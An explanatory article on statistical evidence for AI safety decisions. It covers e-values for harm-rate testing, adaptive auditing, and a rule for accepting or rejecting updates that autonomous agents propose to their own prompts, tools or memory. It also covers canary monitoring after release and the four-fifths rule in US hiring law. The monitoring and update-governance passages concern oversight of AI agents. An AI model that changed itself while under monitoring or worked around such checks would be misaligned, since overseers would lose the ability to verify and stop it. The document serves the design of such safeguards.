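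### Evidence that remains valid at any stopping time

E-values let testers look at the results as often as they like. Ramdas and colleagues explain them as a bet against the null hypothesis. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each observation at odds that would be fair, or worse than fair, if the null hypothesis were true. The gambler's current wealth is the e-value. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so a test at the 5% level can reject the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches $20.

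For the chat assistant, the null hypothesis is that the harm rate is at least 1 in 1,000. Before testing, the company decides to bet on a rate of 0.2 in 1,000.

1. Each harmful conversation multiplies the e-value by 0.0002/0.001 = 0.2.
2. Each harmless one multiplies it by 0.9998/0.999, or about 1.0008.
3. After 5,000 conversations with 2 harmful ones, the e-value is 0.2² × 1.0008⁴⁹⁹⁸, or about 2.2.

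This is far below 20, so the assistant does not pass. But the company may continue testing, although it did not plan to. If it finds no more harmful cases, the e-value will reach 20 after about 7,770 conversations in total. A fixed test that allows 2 cases needs 6,300, so the freedom to stop at any time requires about a quarter more conversations here.

E-values correct for checking one system's results early, but not for testing many systems. If the company tests 20 bad versions and releases any whose e-value reaches 20, the chance of at least one false pass can be as high as 64%. With a Bonferroni correction, each version would need an e-value of 400.

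Testers can also use e-values when they choose each case based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim that a system performs well enough on every sufficiently large group of inputs. An auditor who keeps probing suspected weaknesses can sometimes refute this claim with as few as 20 cases. The results do not reveal the average harm rate, because the auditor deliberately looked for difficult cases. Finding no weakness shows that the system is robust only if the auditor's strategy would eventually have found a weakness had one existed.

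### Accept, reject or inconclusive

The test of the chat assistant found 2 harmful cases in 5,000, which was inconclusive. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* includes inconclusive results in a rule for AI agents that propose changes to their own prompts, tools or memory. The developer freezes each proposed version and tests it on new cases.

- Accept: the lower confidence bound shows a worthwhile improvement on at least one main goal, the bounds for all protected abilities rule out more than a small decline, and the version meets every fixed requirement, such as limits on which tools it may use.
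- Reject: the version breaks a fixed requirement, or the data show that it fails one of the statistical ones.
- Inconclusive: the data show neither.

The developer should record rejections and inconclusive results separately, even though the agent keeps its old version in both cases. If the developer uses the test results to revise a version, the revised version needs new test cases.

The rule also limits the total error rate over an unlimited series of proposals. If the limit is 5%, the first proposal is allotted about 3.0 percentage points, the second 0.76 and the tenth 0.03. The count never restarts, so a developer cannot regain the first proposal's larger share after a failure. If the whole share for the chat assistant's tenth version went to one test of the harm rate, the version would need about 8,100 conversations without a harmful one to pass.

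Half of each share goes to checking the automated judge against a more reliable procedure. The paper simulates campaigns of ten proposals, about half of them harmful, with a judge that overrates the new version. At the highest level of overrating, a rule that used the judge's scores without correction let through at least one harmful proposal in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns, while the corrected rule let through none. But with 5,000 test cases and 5,000 calibration cases for each measure, the corrected rule accepted only 66% of the beneficial proposals. The simulations did not involve a real agent.

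### Monitoring after release

An accepted version then goes through a canary release, in which it handles a small share of the traffic with limited permissions. The developer sets the stopping conditions in advance and names someone with the authority to stop the release. The version must not change itself during this period, because the developer would then be monitoring a different version from the one tested.

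Such monitoring can correct a wrong estimate from the tests. Suppose the chat assistant's harm rate is 0.4 in 1,000 in tests but 1.5 in 1,000 with real users. The company monitors it with an e-value against the null hypothesis that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and bets on a rate of 1.5 in 1,000. If the company detects every harmful conversation, it will raise the alarm after roughly 28,000 conversations on average, by which time about 41 people will have received dangerous advice.

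If the company detects only one harmful conversation in five, it will record a rate of 0.3 in 1,000, which looks better than the test result, so the alarm will probably never sound. Many people who follow bad medical advice will not report it, and some will not connect it with a later illness. Having more users would not solve this, because the company would miss the same share of cases. If harm also takes 60 days to become visible, then at 10,000 conversations a day about 900 people would have received dangerous advice before the first case came to light.

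The same statistics can be used to monitor a single answer while a model is writing it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a method that scores each partial answer and compares how likely the scores are for incorrect and for correct answers. The ratio is an e-value if both probabilities are known. In practice they have to be estimated from past answers, so the guarantee depends on how well those answers represent new ones.

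Even fast detection helps only with harm that the company can stop or undo. The company can restore the old assistant within minutes, but that does not cure a patient whom the new one has harmed. Restoring an agent's earlier settings also does not recover money it may have sent or records it may have deleted. For agents with such powers, the paper on self-generated updates suggests running the new version without letting it act, or requiring human approval for each action. If one failure could be catastrophic, the company needs the evidence before release.

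### The four-fifths rule and significance in US hiring law

US employment law has used a fixed tolerance and a significance test side by side for decades. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for a selection method that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even without intending to discriminate, unless the method is job-related and necessary for the business. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted guidelines with a rule of thumb. The agencies generally treat a selection rate for any group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

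The two criteria can disagree in both directions.

| Selection rates | Applicants in each group | Ratio of rates | Four-fifths rule | p-value for equal rates | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 1,000 | 0.83 | Passes | under 0.0001 | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| 40% and 60% | 20 | 0.67 | Fails | 0.34 | 0.35 to 1.27 |

In the first case, chance is a poor explanation for the gap, but the gap is within the tolerance. In the second, the gap is large, but it would have reversed if four decisions in each group had gone the other way. Judging by the intervals, the underlying ratio in either case could be above or below 0.8, so a test with that margin would be inconclusive.

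The four-fifths rule does not account for sample size. If an employer selects from two groups of 20 and every applicant has a 50% chance of selection, the rule will flag a difference about 46% of the time. A significance test, by contrast, can flag a trivial gap in a large sample, such as selection rates of 50.0% and 50.5% with 100,000 applicants in each group (p = 0.025).

The 1978 guidelines addressed both problems. They allowed agencies to find adverse impact above the four-fifths line if the difference was statistically and practically significant, and to disregard a larger difference based on small numbers. Courts have relied more on statistical significance. In Hazelwood School District v. United States (1977), the Supreme Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as evidence against chance. In Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust (1988), four justices described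 the four-fifths rule as no more than a rule of thumb for courts. In Jones v. City of Boston (2014), a federal appeals court considered a drug test that more than 98% of both Black and white police officers passed. It held that a statistically significant difference was enough for the officers' initial case and did not also have to be large.

The sampling assumptions here differ from those in a safety test. An employer's records cover every past applicant, so the ratio describes those decisions without sampling error. The significance test compares those decisions with what chance might have produced if selection had ignored group membership. Neither figure shows how the algorithm will treat future applicants, who may have different qualifications or apply for different jobs.

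SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the EEOC has approved a final rule withdrawing the guidelines, which contain the federal four-fifths rule of thumb. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the vote on 8 December 2026 was 2 to 1 and that liability for disparate impact under Title VII remains. Title VII contains neither a four-fifths rule nor a significance level, and this liability applies to hiring algorithms as it does to other selection methods.

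An employer whose algorithm has a ratio of 0.83 can therefore no longer rely on the EEOC's rule of thumb, and applicants can still present a significant difference in court. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent audit and publish the ratios between groups, but it does not set a minimum ratio.
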